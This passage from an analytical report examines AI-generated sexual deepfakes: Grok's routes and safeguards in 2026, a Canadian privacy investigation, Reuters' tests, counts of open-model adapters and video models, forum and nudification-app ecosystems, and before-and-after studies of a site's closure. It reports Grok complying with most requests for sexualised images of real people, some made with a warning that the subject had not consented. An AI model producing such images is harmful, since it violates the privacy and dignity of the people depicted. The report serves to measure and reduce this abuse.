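|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok replies | Anyone who can see the conversation | Paying subscribers only, plus a block on sexualised deepfakes | None, but X announced the block |
| Grok tab on X | The user, unless they share a link | None | The same block |
| Standalone app and website | The user, unless they share a link | None | The same block, according to xAI |
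| API | The developer, and whoever uses the developer's app | None reported | None reported |

Journalists' observations on 9 January support xAI's sequence. NBC News reviewed @Grok's replies that morning and found that the account had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people, which a paywall alone would not have achieved. The reporters then took photos of a clothed person who had agreed to the test and asked Grok to edit them. The standalone app put the person into a revealing swimsuit and sexualised settings, and the tab on X also still complied with such requests, in both cases without requiring payment. CNN (2026) reported that the new "Edit Image" button also remained open to everyone.

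This comparison is the closest the case comes to an experiment. On the same day, one company's model refused a request made in a public reply and granted a similar one made in private. The difference must have come mainly from the pipeline around each route rather than from anything the model had learned. The evidence is limited to one morning's reading and one person's photographs, but the contrast was so large that the small sample matters little.

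xAI changed what @Grok would do for all its users practically overnight, which makes the 11-day delay harder to excuse. The Commissioner concluded that the companies could have built strong safeguards before launch at a comparable cost and still offered image editing.

### Separating the paywall from the content rule

A paywall restricts who may use the tool, whereas a content rule restricts some requests from all users, paying or not. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that X had previously offered image-making free, with daily limits. After the change, as TechSpot pointed out, users had to have their details and a payment card on file. That probably deters people who would only try the tool for free or who fear being traced, but subscribers can still make the same pictures as before.

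The best evidence on their effects comes from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). In a sample of 20,000 images that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

The measures of 8 January are a much more likely cause of this fall than the rule that X announced on 14 January. The second sample comes from 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall had already happened when X announced the rule. The size of the fall suggests that blocking pictures of people in minimal attire did more than the paywall. Suppose that @Grok posts 1,000 pictures and half show people in minimal attire. If a paywall removes nine in ten users of every kind, 100 pictures remain, and half of them still show minimal attire. If a block instead stops nine in ten of the minimal-attire pictures and nothing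 else, 550 remain, of which 50, or about 9%, show minimal attire.

The observed fall looks like the effect of a content block. Conger and colleagues say the number of pictures of all kinds dropped significantly after 8 January, and the paywall probably contributed to that drop. In the formula for acts prevented, the paywall mainly reduces s, the share of abusive acts that people attempt through the product, while the content rule raises b, the share of attempts that the product blocks.

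This reasoning depends on subscribers wanting roughly the same pictures as everyone else, and they may not. Other things also changed in the same fortnight. Regulators in several countries had contacted the companies, X was threatening to suspend users, and the story was widely reported. Some people may have stopped asking because they were frightened or bored. The first sample also ended a week before the highest count, so it may not reflect what users were asking for just before the restrictions. Because @Grok never had a paywall without a content block, outsiders cannot measure the effect of the paywall alone.

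In March, X told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X had not said what total it had halved. AI Forensics' figure fell further, by at least four fifths, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because AI Forensics measured the share of pictures showing minimal attire, which many people would not count as violations.

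### What remained possible after 14 January

The restriction X announced covered editing images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" and applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Gizmodo took it to cover both @Grok and the tab. Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis on X but would still produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Any rule of this kind has to specify which clothing is too revealing, and some users will ask for the most revealing clothing it still allows.

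Accounts conflict on whether the block covered the app and website. xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended the block to both on 14 January. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the restrictions did not apply to either. AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than @Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations between users and Grok, and Desmarais reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

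The accounts may be partly compatible. xAI meant its block to protect identifiable people, while an app with an adult mode could still generate images of invented ones. The 2,000 conversations presumably came from users who had shared links, since outsiders cannot otherwise read them, and those users may not be typical. But AI Forensics found that the app could still sexualise individuals. On 19 January, it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to the French authorities.

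Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes a more direct test. After X announced new limits on Grok's public output, nine reporters asked the chatbot for sexualised pictures of people, sometimes warning it that the subjects did not consent. Grok met 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one. The samples are small enough that the drop could be due to chance. Even at the lower rate, someone who asked twice would usually get a picture.

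Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. A hosted product can therefore turn down a plain request, and putting a capable image model online did not make Grok's failures in early 2026 inevitable. However, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a Wired report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis. Reuters' test shows how products respond to someone who asks openly, which is probably how most casual users begin, but it shows little about how they respond to people who keep trying.

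### Where the blocked users went

On 9 January, anyone @Grok refused could open a tab on the same site and try again for free. Switching took them far less effort than it took the film pirates in the British blocking studies, who had to find an unfamiliar website. If many @Grok users switched, the restriction moved much of the abuse into private chats rather than preventing it.

The public evidence cannot show how many users moved from X to Grok's app. The app ranked fifth among free apps in Apple's store in mid-January, according to Sherwood News. Some of the new users may have come because the replies on X no longer worked, but weeks of worldwide publicity would also have raised downloads. The counts by Oh, the Center and The New York Times covered only pictures that Grok had posted on X, not private use, so a large shift to the app would have looked like a reduction in abuse in all of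 them.

xAI was the only party that might have filled the gap, because the requests ran on its servers. When the Commissioner asked for a breakdown of the harmful images from standalone Grok, the company replied that it had no reliable method of producing one. It also gave no figures on whether its January measures had worked there.

Even if everyone who used the public route had switched to private chats, the harm would have changed somewhat. A picture made in a private chat has no ready-made audience, does not appear under the victim's own post, and doesn't show onlookers how to make another. Its maker can still save it and send it to the victim's classmates. Closing the public route was therefore useful against harassment on X, but much less so against someone who wanted the picture for private use or blackmail.

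### The Canadian findings

The Commissioner published the results of the investigation on 11 June 2026, finding that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies had argued that users were responsible for what they made, but the Commissioner held the companies accountable because they had built, hosted and offered the tool.

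The report also describes xAI's earlier risk assessment, which did not examine @Grok separately because xAI considered the account merely "an alternative means of access" to existing functions. The Commissioner disagreed, because a picture from @Grok goes to everyone who can see the conversation. The disagreement matters beyond Canadian law because a developer that tests a model once and treats every further route as the same product will overlook whatever a new route adds, such as @Grok's audience.

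xAI had thought about malicious users, but apparently imagined only a few of them. It limited how much people could do without logging in, so that serious misuse would leave a trail to an account that it could close. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk. It had not considered that a very large number of people might make such images from their own accounts. But a user who saw thousands of others doing the same thing in public, days after the owner had joked about bikinis, had little reason to expect any consequences.

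Reports from the public caught only a small part of the problem. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII in response to reports from Canadian users. There is no estimate of how many of the millions of pictures showed or reached Canadians, but victims cannot report pictures they never see, such as those in other people's private chats.

The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, and the office has no power to order a suspension, according to a news release on the findings (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). But they agreed to annual audits by an independent third party and to quarterly reports with statistics. xAI also said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. In the standalone version of Grok, it said it had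 stopped non-paying users from making pictures and videos in the Imagine tab and limited what they could make in the chat.

The standalone version received its content block months before its paywall, whereas @Grok got both at once. If xAI kept good records, it could use this difference to estimate the effect of each measure. The Commissioner found that the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards were effective, and considered the complaint unresolved. The day after the report appeared, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such material still on the platform.

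### Late 2026

xAI has continued to develop the model and to sell access to it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, list Grok Imagine Image 2.0 among the image generators available on 1 October, with local editing, reference pictures and an API that processes requests in batches. The batch feature suits a business that needs thousands of product pictures. It also makes the API important to watch, and that is the one route on which neither the journalists nor the Commissioner reported any test.

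The dispute has moved to the courts. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In late November and early December three American states sued Musk's companies (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*; MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

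There is still no public figure for how much abuse the current version allows. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot measure how common misuse is for any of the latest image models. The quarterly statistics that xAI and X promised the Commissioner could begin to show how common it is for Grok, provided they cover the private routes and are published.

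## Counts of the tools behind abusive images

Outsiders can rarely see what people make in private with Grok or any other hosted model. Use of open models is much more visible, because users publish adapters for them, discuss them on forums and post what they make. Several research teams have counted this public material. Their counts show which tools are in circulation and who supplies them, but they show much less about how many people each tool has harmed.

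### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

The simplest comparison is between two image models released four months apart in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind its own filters, while Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of particular people, but they describe a very different history for Stable Diffusion.

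At first, people misused the model mainly to make sexual images of celebrities. Stability AI had issued a licence and a user agreement with the weights, but it could not enforce either on other people's computers. In September 2022 a new technique let users train the model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs. A few pictures from social media or a school yearbook were then enough to target someone who wasn't famous. Hobbyists also trained versions of the model on sexual images and built simple interfaces that people with no technical background could use.

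Kamachee and colleagues cite three sets of figures from the next two years. ActiveFence, a company that tracks online abuse, reported that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Graphika, which studies online networks, found that 34 providers of such images together had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though some of these were about things other than images, such as guides to grooming children.

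This history suggests that the open release made abuse much easier, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from access alone, because the two models were also trained on different data. OpenAI removed sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, while Stable Diffusion's contained many. An open model trained on filtered data might have attracted fewer abusers, and a hosted model with weak filters can produce abusive images on a huge scale, as Grok later did.

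The release of Stable Diffusion may also have contributed to DALL-E 2's clean record. During the four months when DALL-E 2 had no comparable open rival, OpenAI was still admitting users from a waiting list. By the time anyone could sign up, some of the people who wanted sexual images had probably gone to Stable Diffusion. If a few people made NCII with DALL-E 2 and kept it private, researchers would probably never have found out.

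Another weakness of the figures for later years is that none of them shows which model made the images. Reports can also increase because more people recognise this kind of abuse and know where to report it.

### Adapters for imitating real people

Model libraries show more directly what people have built on open models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) searched Civitai for every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five of the models were LoRA adapters.

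Many of the people these models imitate are not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

It is harder to say how many of these models people used for NCII. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to keep that purpose out of the tags. Some hinted at it in the description, such as by mentioning that the training pictures were explicit. But other people may have wanted an actor's face for a joke or a film poster. The same adapter may serve both purposes, since it can supply the face while the underlying model supplies the nudity. The count is therefore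 best read as the number of public tools for imitating real people, many of which could also produce NCII.

Downloads are an equally loose measure of use, because someone who downloads an adapter may never open it or may make thousands of pictures with it. The average is about 430 downloads per model, but the 100 most popular models account for nearly a tenth of all downloads. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons.

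The supply side is much smaller. These models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded just one, though one account had uploaded 975. Users could tip the uploaders, but tips for all 34,439 models totaled roughly $1,500, so most uploaders were presumably not doing it for tips.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, using names and descriptions from Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They judged that 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" jumped in the month Flux came out. This suggests that a better open model can add to the risk even when older ones are already available, although some uploaders may only have been remaking old adapters for Flux.

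The libraries' rules seem to have made some difference. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic images of minors, which the site banned and actively looked for. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Models of real adults were plentiful, and the site had no clear ban on them until 2025, after this count.

A year later, in May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms that often appear in the names of models for making NCII or CSAM, and still found more than 29,000 models. Several of the terms also have innocent uses, so the count is only a rough indication.

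Besides downloading files from the site, people used Civitai to train 446,000 adapters in 2024, by Civitai's own count. A company can police adapters trained on its servers more easily than those trained at home, because it can inspect the training pictures before training starts.

### Open video models and what their developers report

For video, Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure which open models people use most for sexual content. They started with ten model families, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in a month. They counted search results for each family in three places: Reddit, two libraries of models (Civitai and an archive of it), and the videos posted on Civitai. The Reddit searches covered three forums for AI-made sexual content and three general ones, each with over 100,000 members.

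The table gives each model's share of the sexual results. The number in brackets is that share divided by the model's share of the other results, as in their figures for Grok.

| Open video model | Share of sexual results on Reddit (ratio) | Share of sexual models in the libraries (ratio) | Share of sexual videos on Civitai (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.x | 40.1% (2.54) | 62.0% (1.50) | 94.1% (1.04) |
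| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (1.90) | 7.8% (0.89) | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (0.70) | 15.9% (0.67) | 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 5.9% (2.33) | 1.0% (0.17) |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four models as disproportionately used for sexual content, but the evidence is much stronger for Alibaba's Wan2.x than for the others. Only Wan2.x has a ratio above 1 in every column. LTX-Video has a high ratio among models in the libraries and very low ratios elsewhere. Even for Wan2.x, the figure in the last column mostly reflects general popularity, since the model also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos.

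All ten candidates were open models, so their shares cannot show that open models matter more than hosted ones. Kamachee and colleagues compared only one hosted model, Grok Imagine, and did so before it was widely misused. They also counted all sexual content, assuming that a model popular for sexual videos in general is popular for NCII too. That is plausible, but some sexual videos show invented people or adults who consented. Short search terms such as "Wan" and "SVD" could also have picked up unrelated posts.

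They next looked for differences in safeguards that might explain these patterns, but developers had published very little about their safeguards. They checked the ten models' technical reports and licences for five kinds of measure: filtering the training data, training the model to resist misuse, testing it for sexual content, releasing it in stages, and banning NCII in the licence.

Safeguards were most common in licences, where five of the ten banned NCII. Alibaba's report had one sentence about filtering sexual content from the training data. The developers of Cosmos described tests for sexual content, and those of CogVideoX said in an email that they had done some filtering and testing, without giving details. No developer reported training a model to resist misuse or releasing it in stages. Kamachee and colleagues found nothing in any of the five categories for three of the models.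 They had written to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the search covered only documents in English. The few reports found also do not closely match how much each model was used for sexual content. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no safeguards, had only 0.2% of the sexual results on Reddit, while Alibaba's model had 40% even though the company reported filtering. Quality and ease of use probably matter a great deal. Without details of Alibaba's filter, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was badly designed or whether users trained the missing content back in.

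### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's image models allow a better comparison, because the same company released three versions with open weights and changed how it filtered the training data. The training data for version 1 included sexual images. For version 2, the company removed adult content with an automatic filter. Its report on the next version, SDXL, does not describe how it handled such content, but Kamachee and colleagues think the company included it again after users complained.

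They searched Civitai for images made with each version, using three words for sexual content. They also counted the models that people had built on each version and tagged as sexual.

| Version | First release | Search results for sexual images | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
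| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, so the true totals for version 1 and SDXL could be much higher. Even by the displayed counts, version 1 has about 1,400 times as many sexual results as version 2. Kamachee and colleagues call the filtering a notable success.

The last column makes the result look less dramatic. Dividing the number of sexual models by the ratio gives roughly 76,000 non-sexual models built on version 1, 930 on version 2 and 28,000 on SDXL. People built far fewer models of any kind on version 2 than on version 1. The number of sexual models fell by 99.5% and the number of other models by almost 99%. Relative to other uses, sexual use fell by a factor of about two and a half, which is a real difference but much smaller than a factor of 1,400.

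The filter may have made version 2 unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues found a Reddit post claiming that users had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual content. If that was the main reason, the fall in harmless models is partly a side effect of the filter, and the larger figures better measure the filter's effect. Honest users would also have lost a good deal, because the hobbyists who built harmless tools left too.

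But another post described version 2 as poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as sexual content, and a filter for nudity has little to do with an artist's style. Version 1 also had a three-month head start, during which people built adapters and wrote guides for it. Someone choosing a model would see far more material for version 1 and have less reason to switch. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design and in users' preferences may have contributed. SDXL could make better pictures of all kinds, so its popularity for sexual images may not have come only from a change in the training data.

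The figures also don't show that the filter reduced the total number of sexual images, let alone NCII. Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1 and later move to SDXL. A fairer test would be a period in which every good open model had filtered training data, but no such period has occurred yet.

### Skilled and unskilled users on two forums

The people behind these images vary widely in skill, and *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found that those with different levels of skill tend to gather in different places. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads devoted to making and sharing NCII, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual content, all dated from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They worked only with text and never viewed the images. They coded a sample by hand and used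 software to label the rest of the 4chan comments. The software was good at identifying mentions of tools but less reliable at identifying what a commenter was doing, such as asking for help or giving it.

On 4chan, people mostly wanted to make images themselves. The comments contained 13,834 mentions of adapters and 10,009 of models, but only 284 of ready-made nudification products. When someone shared a link to such a product, 30% of the reactions were negative. Guides that users passed around led to 156 adapters imitating 141 female celebrities and no men. Some users still relied on hosted models. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion.

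On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of 54 commercial nudification apps. Two thirds of these included a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits when a new customer pays. More than 1,000 users posted such links, most only once or a few times, so the apps' customers seem to do much of the advertising. Some of the activity looked automated. In October 2025, the operator of the most heavily promoted app reserved the right to cancel rewards, and mentions of the app then dwindled. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments mentioned consent.

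The researchers searched Reddit specifically for apps, which somewhat exaggerates this contrast. Counting mentions of a single model allows a more even comparison. The most popular nudification model on 4chan came up 1,049 times in the 4chan comments and 18 times in the Reddit sample. The 4chan sample is 3.6 times as large, so the model still came up about 16 times as often per post there.

Some people move from asking for images to making them. About 1.3% of the 4chan comments came from instructors, meaning people who gave instructions or shared tools. Most users were anonymous, but Medeiros and colleagues could follow 391 who used names. Of these, 172 posted images they had generated, and 71 of the 172 had started out doing something else, usually joining in discussions. Forty of the 71 had contact with an instructor before posting their first image. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that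 action against instructors could slow the spread of these skills. That seems reasonable, but people who have already decided to learn are the most likely to talk to an instructor, so some of the 40 would probably have learned anyway.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied images and videos from a 4chan board where people post a photograph and ask others to turn it into sexual content. Over 41 days in early 2026 they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos of this kind. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each one. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and it attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan.

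These shares leave out 2,363 photographs in which someone had altered only the clothed parts of the body, because the detector often mistakes such pictures for real ones. Nudification tools typically produce this kind of picture. The detector also identifies only the model, not how a person accessed it, so an image from Stable Diffusion could come from someone's own computer or from an app that runs the model for its customers.

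Three quarters of the 16,876 requests on the board concerned people who were not celebrities. Among the finished items the share was 55.8%, but that figure is less certain because Cui and colleagues used an AI system to recognise celebrities, and it classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If all its mistakes were celebrities it failed to recognise, the true share could be below half. They contrast their result with a share of 4.7% in earlier research, but much of that research covered a site that allowed only celebrities, so the difference does not measure how far abusers have shifted towards ordinary people.

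The models used give some support to the researchers' view that technical progress has put ordinary people at greater risk. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the images of celebrities but 18.2% of the other images. Training an adapter for a specific person usually takes at least 20 photographs, which are easy to find for celebrities. Newer methods can work from one photograph, so an abuser can use them on almost anybody.

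Most people who asked for an image did not get one. Cui and colleagues looked for the same face elsewhere in the thread and matched 22.6% of requests with a response. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 image requests (0.4%) received a response. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Medeiros and colleagues counted labelled replies and did not study a board set up for requests. But both suggest that far more people want these images than can make them.

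A few suppliers post a large share of the material. Cui and colleagues found 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items. Together they had posted 4,981, about a fifth of the total, and one had posted 780. Some advertised paid work on private channels, and some accepted only requests that included the victim's name and relationship to the requester. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice.

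### From an open model to an app

Someone whose request goes unanswered can turn to a nudification tool. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 websites that sell nudification. The price can be as low as $0.06 per image, according to Cui and colleagues' summary of the findings.

The number of customers is uncertain. An article from USENIX mentions a site whose operators claim more than 100,000 daily users, but they have an obvious interest in making it look popular. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports 1.98 million visits in October 2025 to the main address of one well-known tool, or about 64,000 a day. One person can visit many times, and some visitors make nothing. Even so, a single tool of this kind probably reaches far more people than the forum threads do.

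Apps that look more respectable reach even more people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies. The project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, though many presumably wanted a different feature.

Kamachee and colleagues describe how these products connect to open models. A developer publishes a model, and a library hosts it. Other people download it, train it further on sexual content and upload the new version, which somebody else may modify again. An operator puts one of these versions behind a website with an upload button and a payment page. The customer needs no technical skill, because a small number of people with direct access have already done the difficult work.

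Some of those people sell their skills one job at a time. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* describes 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a general freelancing website. Of these, 82.8% included features that could be used for deepfakes. Some sellers would train a sexual model or adapter to order, so customers could get one without knowing how to make it. The researchers had not seen this service documented before. Many sellers targeted people with accounts on OnlyFans and similar sites, so some customers may have wanted images of themselves or of invented characters.

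If most apps do run on open models, direct and indirect access are closely linked, because one person who downloads a model can serve thousands of customers who would never have downloaded it themselves. A survey that counted only the abusers who had ever run a model themselves would then badly underestimate the effect of open release.

The evidence for this last connection is mostly indirect. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* describes nudification services as built on open-source models. But in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, two of the same researchers and a colleague write that they know of no study of which models the apps use, because the operators do not say. Open models are the most likely, since they are free and no provider can cut off an operator's access. Some operators may instead use a hosted model whose provider has not noticed or does not object. Researchers could run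 the apps' pictures through a detector, as Cui and colleagues did with images from 4chan, but detectors are least accurate on partly edited photographs.

### What the counts cannot see

All these methods detect open models more easily than hosted ones. Libraries such as Civitai list each adapter's base model and download count. People who run models themselves often need help, so they discuss their software on forums. Someone who types a request into a hosted app needs no advice and can save the result without telling anyone, and any record the provider keeps is not public.

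The counts could be far off if users of one kind of model leave public traces more often than users of the other. Suppose 1,000 people make NCII with an open model and 1,000 with a hosted one, and 10% of the first group and 1% of the second leave a public trace. Researchers would find 100 users of the open model and ten of the hosted one, and would conclude that open models account for 91% of the abuse, when the true share is half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates.

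The choice of websites adds to the problem. Kamachee and colleagues looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no way to count models or videos. Those that did included Civitai and its archive, which exist to share downloadable models, so hosted models were unlikely to appear there much.

People who post their images may also differ from those who don't. ISD found that a common motive was to humiliate the victim publicly, which gives people a reason to post. People who make images for private use or blackmail have good reasons to stay off public forums, so the forum studies probably miss many of them, whether they use open or hosted models.

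The absolute numbers for open models are probably too low as well, because outsiders can't count the adapters that people keep on their own computers or trade in private groups, or the images made with them. The published counts may therefore overstate the share of abuse that involves open models while still underestimating the total amount of that abuse.

Comparisons between two open models are less affected by this bias because both leave the same kinds of trace, so the figures for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 are easier to interpret, despite their other problems. Counts taken on one website before and after it changes its rules are also less affected, provided that people do not move their activity somewhere less visible.

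## Before-and-after studies of closing a route

When a website that people use for abuse closes, activity there falls to zero whether the users have stopped or gone elsewhere. To find out which happened, researchers have to track activity in the places users might go next and estimate what it would have been if the site had stayed open.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) makes a before-and-after comparison for two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had already indicated support, so the bill was almost certain to become law. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes,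 shut down after a service provider permanently cut it off. The Act may have prompted the provider's decision, but nobody has confirmed this.

Because the events came a week apart, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as a single event. They looked for changes on three other forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. Two of the forums are anonymized as Website A and Website B. Website A has a section for fakes of fairly well-known adults. On Website B, users tag their own uploads, with tags that include "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third forum is a 4chan board for sexual requests. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86.1% opened with a request for a fake sexual image of a real person. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

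### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A plain count before and after the events could mislead, because a forum may already be growing or may go quiet every summer. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for the affected part of a forum out of parts that the events should not have affected. Here those were sections of the same site for other kinds of pornography. The stand-in is a weighted mix:

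Ŷ(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

Y₁ to Yₙ are the numbers of posts in the unaffected sections in week t. The weights, w₁ to wₙ, cannot be negative and add up to 1. Software chooses them so that Ŷ matches the number of posts in the affected section as closely as possible before the event. After the event, Ŷ is calculated with the same weights and estimates how many posts the section would have had without the event. The estimated effect is the actual number of posts minus Ŷ.

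Suppose a section for fakes gets 100 posts a week, and the average of two other sections, which get 60 and 140, has tracked it well. If those two rise to 80 and 160, their average predicts 120 posts for the fakes section. If that section gets 170, the estimated effect is 50 extra posts a week, although the count rose by 70.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each unaffected section as if it had been the affected one. They then ranked all 27 sections by how sharply each departed from its mix. If there had been no real effect, the affected section would rank first by chance about 4% of the time.

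| Forum section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the mix | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | New posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
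| Website B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |

Activity rose clearly in three of the five sections, and the other two showed no clear change. The extra posts amount to nearly half of the average weekly total in Website A's section, about a third on the 4chan board and about a ninth under Website B's "AI-generated" tag. The 4chan increase of 3,294 posts a week includes replies as well as requests. It is also the least certain of the three increases, because with only nine other boards for comparison, a board has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck.

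### Why the rise is not all displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms instead of suppressing it. There is fairly strong evidence that it did not suppress activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that the extra activity came from MrDeepfakes.

For one thing, Website A seems to have gained more contributors than MrDeepfakes had. It gained an extra 111 newly active contributors a week, or nearly 2,600 over the 23 weeks after the events, whereas an earlier count found that only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is loose, since "newly active" means only that someone had not posted for two months, so the same person can count twice. Some people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may also have started posting once it was gone. Even so, much of the growth probably came from somewhere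 other than MrDeepfakes.

Website A also began to pull away from its mix in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the deadline for websites to complete risk assessments under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts hardly changed, at 762.7 a week, but the break from the earlier pattern looked much sharper. They suggest that users may have anticipated the new laws and changed sites early, which is possible, but users who moved in March were not reacting to the closure.

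The growth on 4chan is hard to attribute to the closure of MrDeepfakes for a different reason. MrDeepfakes was best known for fakes of celebrities, so Website A is a natural replacement, but people on the 4chan board mostly wanted images of private individuals. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so the board was still recovering when the House passed the Act.

Better tools could explain some of the increase on all three forums. The synthetic control is a mix of ordinary pornography, so it cannot reflect anything that makes AI fakes in particular more popular. Kamachee and colleagues write that video models reached in 2025 the stage image models had reached in 2022. If that led people to post more AI-made material, the method would wrongly attribute the extra posts to the Act and the closure. Website B's results fit this explanation, because posts tagged "AI-generated" increased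 while those tagged "Fakes" did not. The "AI-generated" tag may also cover invented people, and some users may have stopped using the "Celebrities" tag because of the Act.

The study tests the effect of announcing a law more than the effect of enforcing it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on any of the three forums, and platforms did not have to remove images on request until May 2026, well after the study ended. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act covers people who publish images and the platforms that host them, but not people who ask for images or teach others to make them. Some 4chan users said they kept more extreme material for private messaging groups because they thought the law did not apply there. Counts of public posts would miss this shift to private groups.

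Most importantly, neither event took away anyone's model. Someone with an image model on their computer on 4 May still had it on 6 May, and nudification tools still worked. MrDeepfakes gave people an audience and a community, so its closure is weak evidence of what would happen if they could no longer make the images.

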